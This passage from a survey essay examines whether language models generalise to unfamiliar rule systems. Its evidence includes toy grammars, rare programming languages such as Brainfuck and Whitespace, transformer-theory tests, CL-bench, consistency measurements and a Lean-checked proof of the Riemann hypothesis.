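Access to tools did not guarantee high scores. The March version of Sharma and Chopra's paper also includes two agents with an interpreter, based on GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. They scored 13.8% and 12.5% on Brainfuck, and both scored 8.8% on Befunge-98. Opus 4.6 reached 80% on both languages a few months later. Better models probably explain part of the improvement, but the earlier and later agent tests may also have differed in other ways.

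It is also unclear which models produced the March scores. The first version of the paper attributes the best results to GPT-5.2. A revision in May attributes identical results to GPT-5.4 xhigh, although it reports a different setting for how random the models' answers were. Two models are very unlikely to solve exactly the same number of problems with every method, so a reader can't tell whether 11.2% is a score for GPT-5.4. Its score without tools was probably low in any case. The revision reports that GPT-5.4 solved only 3.8% of the Brainfuck problems when given eight attempts at each.

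### Are these languages unfamiliar or just difficult?

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores to scarce training data, but Brainfuck would be awkward even for someone who had seen a lot of it, because programs without named variables or functions are long and easy to break. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't explain scores close to zero, since models have solved olympiad problems in mathematics and even some open research problems. But a model that is good at finding proofs can still lose its place in a string of thousands of nearly identical symbols.

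The repository counts only roughly measure what a model has seen. Tagging is optional, and a repository tagged Brainfuck may contain an interpreter written in C and hardly any Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues counted files instead and found about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, whereas the tags give roughly one Brainfuck repository for every 340 Python repositories. Neither count includes tutorials and forum posts. Both support the claim that these languages are much rarer than Python, but they can't show that a model has never learned them.

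Among the rare languages, the number of tagged repositories predicts scores poorly. Brainfuck has about 24 times as many as Befunge-98, but its best prompting score was lower. Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent, solved 70% of the problems in Shakespeare, the rarest of these languages, and 15% in Brainfuck, the most common. If scarcity were the main obstacle, one would expect higher scores in the more common languages.

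The ban on generators is more direct evidence. GPT-5.4 had the same knowledge of Brainfuck in both conditions, but it solved 79 problems when it could write a Python generator and 29 when it couldn't. It must have understood the eight commands well enough to write correct generators. This agent's main problem was evidently keeping long programs consistent, not learning an unfamiliar language. This may not hold for weaker agents or the rarer languages.

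Whitespace is a special case. In the prompting tests, it was the only language in which no model solved anything, but in the agent tests it was the easiest for every agent. The earlier result may say more about how the models had to write their answers than about what they understood:

- **Copying.** The three solved examples in the Whitespace prompt came from the benchmark itself. If the models saw them when they attempted those same problems, copying would have been enough for 3.8%, but they all scored 0%.
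- **Visible characters.** Models often added explanations or formatting to their programs. In Whitespace, visible characters are supposed to have no effect, but Sharma and Chopra report that their interpreter rejected programs that contained them.
- **Editing.** Sharma and colleagues warn that ordinary text editing can corrupt Whitespace programs without anyone noticing. The strongest agents avoided this by writing a generator before they attempted the first problem.

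Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokenisers can reproduce a correct Whitespace program, so splitting text into tokens does not make the task impossible. They interpret the 0% result as a sign of scarce training data. Given the agents' results, it seems at least as likely that the models failed because they had trouble producing a clean file of invisible characters.

Neither study tested people under the same conditions as the models, although that comparison would help. One of the researchers solved most of the problems using only the reference text and an interpreter, which shows that the text can be enough. But the researcher could test and correct each program, so these conditions were closer to the agents' than to those of a model that had to answer at once.

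A fairer test of unfamiliarity would use a new language that is as convenient as Python. If models did badly on it, long strings of symbols could not explain the failure. Sharma and Chopra suggest a related experiment, in which researchers would invent small languages of similar difficulty and vary how much of each a model sees in training. They also planned to add at least 40 private problems in November 2026 and to repeat this every six months, because published problems can end up in training data.

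### Is translation a way around the test?

The agents arguably avoided the difficulty the test was meant to measure. Once Opus had its helper functions, each new Brainfuck problem was largely a Python problem, and models already solve these problems almost perfectly in Python. The unfamiliar rules mattered only in a small part of the code. The method isn't new either, since compilers do the same thing and textbooks explain how to write them. When the agents had to write Brainfuck directly, they failed on about two thirds of the problems.

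But the helper functions had to be correct, and an agent can't write them without understanding the target language. For instance, the usual way to add one cell to another in Brainfuck also sets the first cell to zero, so a program that needs the first value again must copy it beforehand. Python can't correct a misunderstanding of this, because the tests run the Brainfuck program, not the Python one. The weaker agents also had Python and written advice on how to use it, but still failed. Human programmers work in much the same way. Very few write processor instructions by hand, and using a compiler isn't generally considered cheating.

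Which side is right depends on what the score is meant to measure. The 79 out of 80 is very strong evidence that GPT-5.4, working as an agent, can produce working programs in a language it has rarely seen. The score of 29 is more relevant to whether the model can follow unusual rules through a long program without help. The same distinction applies to a model that solves RELIC by writing a program.

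The agents chose a suitable method without being told to and built it well enough to use on dozens of problems, which is more than repeating a memorised answer. But neither score shows that they invented a new procedure, because they had probably seen many programs that generate code, and Brainfuck has existed since 1993. Sharma and colleagues therefore make no formal claim that the languages are out of distribution, and they propose repeating the study with a newly invented language. This would ensure that the models had not seen the language before, but the argument about translation would remain, because an agent could write a generator for the new language too.

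## Which of these tests are out of distribution, and what a pass or a fail shows

Researchers disagree about the label "out of distribution" even when they use the same material. Sharma and Chopra describe the rare programming languages as outside the models' training distribution, while Sharma and colleagues make no such formal claim about the same problems. In one passage, Petty and colleagues describe recognising strings from a grammar as out of distribution for language models, but elsewhere in the same paper they grant that models may already know the task and its standard solutions. Their test uses a new grammar but an old method, so both descriptions are partly right.

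### The tests side by side

| Test | Where the rules come from | Are the training data known? | What is new | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, small networks | Training examples | Yes | New instances, new combinations or greater length, depending on the split | None |
| SCAN, least-to-most prompting | Worked examples in the prompt | No | New combinations, relative to the prompt | A script that expands repeats |
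| RegSet | The prompt | Only the fine-tuning set | New rules, relative to the fine-tuning set | None |
| RELIC | The prompt | No | New rules | None |
| ChomskyBench | The prompt | No | New instances at least, though some rules describe textbook languages such as palindromes | None |
| Random three-state machines | Examples in the prompt | No | Probably new rules, though the number of possible machines is fairly small | None |
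| LingOly-TOO | Puzzle data in the prompt | No | New spelling, with rules that the model may know from the real language | None |
| DataAlchemy | Training examples | Yes, except for two pretrained models | New combinations, other lengths, or operations that nothing explains | None |
| Atom-Task | Fine-tuning examples | Only the fine-tuning set | New combinations and greater length, relative to the fine-tuning set | None |
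| Rule 150 with a hidden entry | Training examples, partly by implication | Yes | One entry of a rule, which the model has to infer | None |
| Rare languages, prompting | A description in the prompt, and perhaps pretraining | No | New instances under rare rules | Up to five rounds of interpreter feedback |
| Rare languages, agents | A reference card, and perhaps pretraining | No | New instances under rare rules | Files, a command line and an interpreter |

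None of these tests establishes a new procedure. The training data is fully known only in tests that use models trained for the experiment, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of the frontier models tested. DataAlchemy's unexplained operations don't fit any of the five kinds of novelty, because a model has no way of finding out what they do.

### Is a freshly sampled grammar out of distribution?

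Suppose a program creates a new random grammar with 300 rules, and a frontier model is asked whether the grammar generates a particular string of 15 symbols. The model answers correctly by filling in the CYK table, a standard textbook method. There are at least four positions on whether it has generalised out of distribution.

The strictest view reserves the label "out of distribution" for tests of models trained from scratch. The phrase compares two sources of data, so anyone who uses it needs to know both. Suresh and colleagues built their small story-trained network for this reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* lists the hidden training data of commercial models among its limitations, because without that data it is hard to estimate how far a test lies from what a model has seen. On this view, the solved grammar may be impressive, but nobody can say whether it was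 out of distribution.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model on known data only partly solves this problem. In the DataAlchemy experiments, the tags had no meaning for the two pretrained models before fine-tuning, but ROT13 is a well-known code that probably appeared under its usual name in both models' pretraining data.

The strict position also seems to demand too much. If a computer has just drawn a 300-digit number at random, we can be confident that no book in a library contains it without reading them all. The argument that freshly sampled rules are enough is similar. There are so many possible grammars that the model can't have memorised the answer for this one. Gupta and colleagues note that the same argument would apply to their machines if the machines had more states. With three symbols and ten states, there are about 3 × 10²⁷ machines, and although some describe the same language, no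 training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

Models can score much lower on new problems than on published ones. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) asked models to construct finite-state machines for given regular languages. All the models answered every factual question about such machines correctly, and they solved 84% to 90% of 90 publicly available problems. On 180 new problems, they solved 21% to 59% when asked directly. Memorised solutions could explain the difference, but the new problems may also have been harder.

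Randomly generating a new grammar for the test rules out a memorised answer, but it doesn't establish that the test is out of distribution. If the developer had trained the model on millions of random grammars from a similar program, the new grammar would be in distribution.

Someone who cares mainly about the method would say that the solved grammar is in distribution. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied, and we don't usually call that generalisation. Filling in the CYK table also repeats one familiar step many times. Liang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their theory. They call a task "compositional OOD" when the whole chain is missing from training but each step comes from the training distribution, and they treat unfamiliar steps as a separate case.

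If familiar steps are enough to make a task in distribution, almost all human reasoning is in distribution too. A mathematician who proves a new theorem by induction is using a method taught in school, and even an original method can usually be broken down into familiar steps. This position also understates how hard it can be to carry out a known method. The models in *Beyond Memorization* had learned the relevant facts and still failed on many new problems. Outsiders can check whether a method is in the textbooks, but they can't check how much training a frontier model has had with it.

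The last position is that the label "out of distribution" has no clear meaning for models trained on much of the internet, and that researchers should speak of degrees or kinds of novelty instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that for language models a shift can be in the goal, in how the model interacts with its surroundings or in hidden assumptions, as well as in the inputs. The book also treats the scoring rule as part of the test distribution. A single label would hide the fact that a Brainfuck problem can be familiar as a programming exercise but written in a rare language and scored under an unusually strict rule about output.

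There is no good measure of how novel a test language is to a model. Sharma and Chopra argue that claims about closed models have to rest on public signs of scarcity, such as the number of code repositories. They add, plausibly, that companies have little commercial reason to train models on esoteric languages. But repository counts were poor predictors of which rare languages the models did badly on.

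For frontier models, it seems best to describe how a test is new rather than label it "out of distribution". This also avoids the need for a single scale of novelty. The solved grammar, for example, has new rules and probably a familiar procedure, and it may or may not be longer than the examples the model has practised on. That description is more informative than the label. If the developer later disclosed that it had trained the model on random grammars, the description would become more precise, but the label might have to be withdrawn. The label is still useful for models trained from scratch, as long as the researcher says which data the test differs from.

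### What a pass can show

A model that gives the right answer may have followed the rules in the prompt, but it may also have used a shortcut. Researchers can test for this by keeping the string and changing one rule. In the grammar for aⁿbⁿ, it is enough to swap two symbols:

```
with T -> S B     aabb is valid      abab is not valid
with T -> B S     aabb is not valid  abab is valid
```

The other four rules stay the same. The second grammar generates ab, abab, ababab and so on. A model that judges the strings by their appearance will give the same answers for both grammars, so it will get two of these four questions wrong. With large random grammars, a program could search for such pairs.

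Simple programs give another check, as the n-grams did for the three-state machines. Near misses make shortcuts less useful, and Petty and colleagues recommend using their code to generate them when testing stronger models. It also helps to use many strings per grammar and count how many grammars a model gets entirely right, because tossing a coin for each of 20 strings has only about one chance in a million of classifying them all correctly.

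These controls separate rule following from shortcuts, but the model could still be following the rules by a memorised method. One could test how flexible that method is by adding a condition that the textbook doesn't cover. For example, the prompt might say that a derivation may use the rule T -> S B at most once. The string aabb is still valid, but aaabbb is not, because its derivation uses that rule twice. The ordinary CYK table would accept both strings, so a model that reliably rejects aaabbb must have changed the method to suit the new condition.

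That would be good evidence that the model can follow rules flexibly, but not that it found a new procedure, since computer scientists have studied many variations on parsing. Researchers would have to control a model's training data to show that it had found a procedure by itself.

### What a fail can show

A wrong answer has even more possible explanations. Each of them suggests a different control:

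| Possible cause | Control that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks a rule | State every rule in the prompt and check that the model can apply each one by itself |
| Small slips accumulate | Test single steps inside partly finished tasks, and compare the overall score with what their error rate predicts |
| The model stops too early | Require the complete working, with enough room to write it out |
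| The format is odd | Put the same rules in several notations, and put a familiar task in the odd notation |
| The model lacks tools | Let it run programs and keep notes |
| The training method was unsuitable | Train the same model on the same material in another way |

The kind of error can suggest whether a model has learned a language's rules. Sharma and Chopra sorted the failures of GPT-5.4 xhigh when it had only a description of the language and the problem. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before the program could start. In Shakespeare, for instance, programs gave lines to characters who had not yet been introduced. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% failed that way, while 35% to 60% ran normally but printed the wrong result. So the model had apparently learned to write valid Brainfuck, and its main difficulty was making the program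 do the right thing. The prompt described the syntax of all five languages, so a failure to follow a rule would mean that the model had not absorbed a rule it had been given.

**Accumulated errors.** The 2024 forum post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that models may fail long tasks simply because they are not reliable enough, since small error rates add up over many steps.

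If a model handled each cut in the CYK table correctly 99.9% of the time on RELIC, with independent errors, it would complete about 57% of the tables for 15-symbol strings without a mistake, and almost none of the tables for 50-symbol strings. Some mistakes wouldn't affect the final answer, and a good solver can skip many cuts, but a model could have learned the method and still fail.

To test this explanation, researchers need to measure how often the model gets single steps right, and they have to choose those steps carefully. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) bounds the chance of failing a combined task by the error rate on single tasks, multiplied by a factor that depends on the situations in the single-task training data. In a combined task, several steps may be ready at once, and the model has to choose among them. Single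 tasks never require that choice, so even perfect accuracy on them can't rule out failure on the combination. A better test for RELIC would give the model a correct, half-finished table and ask for the next entry.

RELIC's falling token counts are consistent with models failing because they put in too little effort, but the experiment did not include a control for this. One control would be to ask for every row of the table and reject answers that leave one out. If accuracy rose, too little effort was at least part of the problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that similar results from Apple came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. He said it would be interesting to revisit the Apple results, and his claim would also be easy to check on RELIC.

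Disguising a familiar problem can make it harder in ways unrelated to reasoning. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives the example of a well-known block-stacking puzzle. To stop models from relying on familiar wording, researchers replaced the words, so that a prompt might say that one object can "feast" another. Other versions used long random strings instead. The post objects that the first version works against English grammar and that people would hardly understand the second. A fairer disguise would use made-up nouns and verbs in normal sentences. A later note in the post says that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both the ordinary and the disguised puzzles, so the earlier failures did not reflect a permanent limit of language models.

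The agent tests with rare languages show how much access to tools can matter, but a model that succeeds with tools may still be unable to follow hundreds of rules without them.

The training method can explain a result mainly when researchers have trained or fine-tuned the model themselves. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on chains of three functions, such as f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), then tested them on single functions and on new chains of two to eight. After ordinary fine-tuning, in which models imitate correct solutions, accuracy on new chains fell quickly as the chains got longer. Adding reinforcement learning gave an average gain of 40.3% on new chains and a much smaller gain on chains the models had already seen.

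When a fine-tuned model fails on a new combination, the cause may be imitation training rather than the network's design. But reinforcement learning doesn't always help much, and its gains on SCAN's length split were small.

The causes can also occur together. An odd format could make each step slightly less reliable, and over a long task those small error rates could add up to near-certain failure. If removing one cause improves results only modestly, that cause may still have been important, because another may be enough to make the model fail.

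### Right answers with faulty working

In the DataAlchemy experiments, some models wrote a wrong intermediate string and then the right answer. Whether this counts as reasoning depends partly on whether the written steps had anything to do with how the model reached its answer, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Quanta Magazine describes several studies:

- Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.
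- The same group found that a model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached a correct solution.
- Researchers at New York University found that meaningless strings of dots could do the job of a readable chain of thought.
- A study of openly available reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of their steps had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

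Petty and colleagues think that misleading chains of thought are less of a problem for RELIC, because they arise mostly when training or the prompt pushes a model towards a particular answer, and RELIC's prompts contain no examples that could do so. Long strings also require more computation than a transformer can do in a single pass, so a model that reliably solves them without tools has to use its intermediate tokens somehow. But the experiment with dots shows that tokens can be useful even when their wording doesn't describe the computation.

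Toy languages avoid some of this uncertainty because a short program can check every replacement in a derivation or every entry in a CYK table. We therefore don't need to trust the written working as an accurate report of what happened inside the model.

A different experiment could test whether the model used its written steps: researchers could interrupt it, change one entry and let it continue. In the table for aabb, the entry for abb is T, and aabb is valid only because of that entry. If researchers replace the T with a dash, a model that relies on the table should reject aabb. If the model still accepts it, the model has either detected the error or reached its answer in some other way, and its next few lines may show which.

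One right answer to a yes-or-no question is hardly evidence of anything if the working is faulty, since a guess would be right half the time. But a model that is almost always right on new grammars, including near misses and changed rules, must have some reliable way of using the rules, even if its written steps are nonsense. It seems reasonable to say that this model solves the task, and to leave open whether its method counts as reasoning. Tal Linzen, who co-wrote RELIC, takes a similar view in Quanta Magazine. He wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever people call it.

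A model's working still matters. Melanie Mitchell argues in the same article that people need right answers for the right reasons if they are to trust a model, and not only in fields where answers are easy to check. A model that uses an unknown method may fail on inputs nobody thought to test. Researchers should therefore score answers and steps separately, as the DataAlchemy experiments did. Outsiders mostly can't do this for the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought.

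### Comparisons with people

Only a few of these tests have human scores: a language of nonsense words similar to SCAN, six of the easier puzzles in altered spelling, and the International Linguistics Olympiad. For the others, researchers mostly compared models with chance or with simple programs.

Human scores would help distinguish between some explanations for a model's failure. If people easily solve a problem in ordinary words but not in a disguised version, the disguise is probably part of the difficulty for models too.

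But a human baseline depends heavily on the conditions. A person who examined one cut per second would need nearly six hours to fill in the full CYK table for a 50-symbol string, not counting the time spent searching hundreds of rules. Nobody could do that in their head. With a suitable computer program, the same person would finish almost at once. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* makes this point with seven-dimensional noughts and crosses, which has simple rules but is extremely hard to play without practice or tools. It concludes that it would be unfair to expect a model to generalise in ways that people can't.

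That is a sensible standard for judging whether a model reasons as generally as people do. It is less suitable for judging whether a model can reliably follow long instructions, because people would normally use notes or software for that. A useful comparison would therefore report people's scores with and without pen and paper, and how much time they had.

Researchers could also use human volunteers to measure the effect of knowing the method. They could give short RELIC problems to computer science students who have learned the CYK table and to people who have never heard of it, then teach the method to half of the second group. The differences in scores would show how much of the task is finding a procedure and how much is carrying it out. This would give a much better idea of what a high score on a new grammar requires, though it would not reveal what a frontier model learned in training.

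## How far results from toy languages carry over to frontier models

Most toy-language experiments test either small networks that the researchers trained themselves or large pretrained models, which makes it hard to tell whether a result for one kind of model holds for the other. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) gave the same tasks to both kinds and found that the small networks' results were a poor guide to the large models'.

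### The same tasks for small and large models

The tasks involve strings of bits or brackets, lookups in a list, and points joined by arrows. The size of a task is the number of bits, symbols, bracket pairs or points. Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments:

- They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch for each task and size, up to size 256, with as many as 65,536 examples. They tested it on new instances of the same size.
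- They trained other small transformers on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. For each task they tried 27 designs, combining three model sizes with nine ways of encoding a symbol's position.
- They gave five pretrained models a description of the task, three solved examples of size 12, and a new instance of size 8 to 128. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers switched off reasoning, so the models had to answer immediately.

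For most tasks, the score is (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A task counts as solved if at least one model scores 90% at the largest size. On a balanced yes-or-no task, that requires 95% accuracy. The table shows ten of the 19 tasks, and its last column gives the results for GPT-5 with reasoning on.

| Task | Small networks, size seen in training | Small networks, longer than in training | Pretrained models, no reasoning | GPT-5 with reasoning |
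|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| Are at least half the bits 1? | Solved | Solved | Not solved | Solved |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved | Solved |
| Which symbol is at a given position? | Solved | Solved for the first 20 positions | Not solved | Solved |
| What came after the last symbol's previous occurrence? | Solved | Solved | Not solved | Solved |
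| The same lookup three times in a row | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved | Solved |
| Which brackets can come next, with nesting at most four deep? | Solved | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Add two binary numbers | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Is a particular arrow in the list? | Not solved | Not solved | Solved | Solved |
| Can one get from one point to another along the arrows? | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved | Solved |

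Altabaa and colleagues gave 17 of the tasks to both the small networks from the first experiment and the pretrained models. The small networks solved six and the pretrained models solved two, with one task in common. We would expect an overlap of about one if success in one group were unrelated to success in the other.

The conditions were very different, though, because a small network had up to 65,536 examples of a single task, while a pretrained model had three. When the task was to find the symbol at a given position, the small networks also had a separate token for every position, so they could learn what each one referred to. A pretrained model had to read an ordinary number and work out which symbol it meant. Pretrained models had some success with this task and with majorities when the inputs were short.

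Researchers have found a circuit for the lookup task in pretrained language models of many sizes. The circuit, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and retrieves what came after it. The pretrained models still failed the task at size 128, so a model may contain a suitable mechanism but not use it reliably when a prompt describes the task in abstract terms.

Reasoning made a much bigger difference than any of this. When GPT-5 wrote intermediate steps, it could solve most of the tasks at size 128, including several that no small network had learned. The main exceptions were brackets and binary addition. The bracket task requires a list of the possible next symbols after every bracket, so an answer at size 128 needs 257 correct lists. Altabaa and colleagues think this format probably caused the failures. In binary addition, GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3%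 to 25% of the questions, depending on the format, but excluding those questions would not have changed the result.

The study tested five models, only one of them (GPT-5) with reasoning, and none was among the strongest by the time the study appeared. The results without reasoning are therefore a poor basis for predicting what current models can do, since they normally reason before answering.

### Theories that fit small networks better than large ones

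Altabaa and colleagues mainly wanted to test seven mathematical theories about which tasks a transformer can do without intermediate steps. These are the results for three of them:

| Basis of the prediction | Small networks, size seen in training (of 19) | Small networks, longer than in training (of 16) | Pretrained models, no reasoning (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free languages | 15 | 10 | 11 |
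| TC⁰ circuits | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Calling every task hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP is a simple programming language whose programs gather information by counting how many symbols so far have a given property. The star-free theory assumes that each attention head, a part of the network that takes in information from other positions, can pick out only one position at a time. TC⁰ is a class of circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose gates can compute the majority value of their inputs.

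C-RASP predicted the small networks' results well, but it and the other theories predicted the pretrained models' results less accurately than calling every task hard would have. The theories' predictions of failure were generally more accurate than their predictions of success. One reason is that a theorist can show that a task is easy by constructing a network that solves it, but training may never find that network.

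A correct prediction of failure can also have the wrong explanation. Several theories imply that no transformer of fixed size can tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s if the string can be any length. But the small networks couldn't learn even the 256 strings of eight bits. After training on 65,536 examples, they got between 50% and 59% right on a sample of those same examples. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was training, since a theory about strings of unlimited length can't explain a failure on 256 short ones.

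Training was also the obstacle when the small networks had to check whether a list contained a given arrow. Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and labelled every arrow as a match or not, instead of labelling only the final answer. The networks then solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%.

Small design choices mattered too. Only five of the 27 designs could do the single lookup on strings of 256 symbols. Only one run of one design succeeded on brackets of one type with unlimited nesting. Someone who had tried a single design would probably have reported that small transformers can't do this.

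### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The strongest evidence that models can work under exact rules comes from mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The proofs Lean accepts form a formal language, because exact rules determine which texts belong to it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with the company's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after four checks:

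- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent programs checked the proof itself. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026) counted 175,187 modules in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, all of which compiled. For comparison, a full derivation of a 50-symbol string in RELIC takes 99 replacements.

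Any general claim that language models can't reason under exact rules is therefore false. Claude, rather than Alpöge, must have worked out most of the detailed steps, because a person who wrote 1,000 lines a day would need more than 46 years to write a text this long. Claude did have expert guidance over months of repeated work, according to a Quanta Magazine account cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). But guidance is not always necessary. The same account describes 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

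The proof is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar rules. Lean and its main library, Mathlib, are public, and Mathlib has nearly two million lines, according to Lean's website. The developers of leading models have almost certainly trained on them. In terms of the five kinds of novelty, the proof's rules are familiar, but it is enormously long and combines known steps in many new ways.

The proof may also involve a new procedure, because nobody had found it before and so no training text could have contained it. But a mathematician cited by Torres says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge also guided the work, so it is hard to say how much of the method was new or who contributed the new parts.

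Lean also reports an error when a step fails, so a model can correct the step and try again. If errors were independent, a writer without that help would have to make fewer than about one error per 25 million lines to have an even chance of completing 17 million without a mistake. The finished proof doesn't show how often Claude's first attempts were wrong. It shows what a model can do with a checker and a lot of work. Similarly, the coding agents did far better on rare languages when they could run their programs.

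Failure outside the training distribution rules out very little of what people want from mathematical reasoning if even a proof of a famous open problem counts as in distribution. People who think reasoning fails outside the distribution would therefore gain little by answering that Lean is inside it.

### Following unfamiliar documents

People often want a model to follow a manual or regulations it has never seen. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks based on 500 long prompts. Experts invented the material, altered existing material, or chose obscure or very recent sources. When the researchers removed the material from the prompts, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so prior knowledge was almost never enough.

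The part of the benchmark most like a toy-language test has 566 tasks about systems of rules, including invented games, mathematical notations and programming languages. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models, solving 23.7% of these tasks and the same share of all tasks. On average, the models solved 17.2% of all tasks. All ten models date from 2025, so these are not scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

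The low scores come partly from strict grading. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them. A model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of tasks with that many. Real criteria are not independent and their number varies, but a model could still score 23.7% with answers that are mostly right.

In one task, the prompt contains the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. A user wants to send hazardous material in gusting wind and asks for a function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the manual contains no such function. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the required airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. The response met two of the four criteria.

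Dou and colleagues also sorted the errors by type, and one answer could have several types. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored relevant material, 62% misapplied it and 35% broke formatting instructions. The language model that graded the answers agreed with human checkers on more than 90% of a sample of 100. That agreement is high enough to show that the tasks were hard for these models, but small differences between the models' scores may not mean much.

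Some patterns from toy languages reappeared. All the models did worse as the input got longer. They also did better when the prompt stated the rules than when they had to find a pattern in data or work within a simulation, where GPT-5.1 scored 18.1%. The data tasks had longer prompts on average, so length may account for part of that difference.

The effect of reasoning carried over less well. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its CL-bench score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Low effort still allows some reasoning, so this doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. But it makes sense that extra steps would help more with counting bits than with noticing a requirement in a long manual. RELIC and the tasks of Altabaa and colleagues put everything relevant in a compact, uniform format, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model will find what matters in an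 ordinary document.

Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about laws and regulations, but most solved less than 15% of those about invented mathematical systems, whose rules are more formal. A test that uses only formal rules could therefore underestimate how well a model follows rules in ordinary language.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured how consistently models answer correctly, which an average score hides. Their 544 questions are easy for most people and come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra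 had the highest consistency score, 92.4%.

A drop of this size needs no special explanation, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. Scores on RegSet fell in the same way when a model had to classify every string for an expression correctly. Small error rates can matter a good deal in large models too, even on easy questions.

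The exam is less informative about rule following, because only 32 questions are about manipulating symbols strictly by rule and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues also started each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the questions are not a random sample of easy ones.

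Toy languages are well suited to measuring consistency, because a program can make thousands of variants of an item by renaming its symbols or reordering its rules. Most toy-language studies report average accuracy instead, so we can't tell from their results whether a model that scores 97% fails occasionally on every kind of item or always on a few kinds.

### Existence proofs, mechanisms and rankings

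A small network's success can refute a claim that transformers in general are incapable of something. Altabaa and colleagues' small networks recognised majorities in strings eight times as long as any in training, which contradicts the theories that rule this out. A larger transformer could presumably represent the same solution, but a particular frontier model may not have learned it, since the pretrained models failed this task without reasoning.

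Small networks are also useful for finding mechanisms, because researchers can change the training data and see what happens. Gray's experiments with a missing rule and Yang and colleagues' experiments with misleading cues each isolated a cause this way. Such results suggest what to look for in a frontier model, but researchers still have to test for it there. DataAlchemy's experiments reproduced one failure in larger models, though only after long fine-tuning on very few patterns.

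Changes that make a toy task harder often make other work harder too, as longer inputs did in both RELIC and CL-bench. Rankings of models carry over less dependably. RELIC scores rose with scores on other benchmarks, but the comparison covered only a few models of very different strength. Models of similar strength can easily change places. On CL-bench, for example, GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.1.

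A low score on a toy language does not show the limit of what a model can do. Better prompts, reasoning, tools, or different training have turned failures into near-perfect scores on several of these tests, sometimes without any change to the model. Mathematical limits also apply only under their assumptions. If a standard conjecture about circuits is true, TC⁰ theory implies that no transformer of fixed size can follow arrows through arbitrarily large networks of points in one pass. The small neural networks and the pretrained models failed at this when they had to answer at once, but GPT-5 could do it for 128 points when it could write out its steps.
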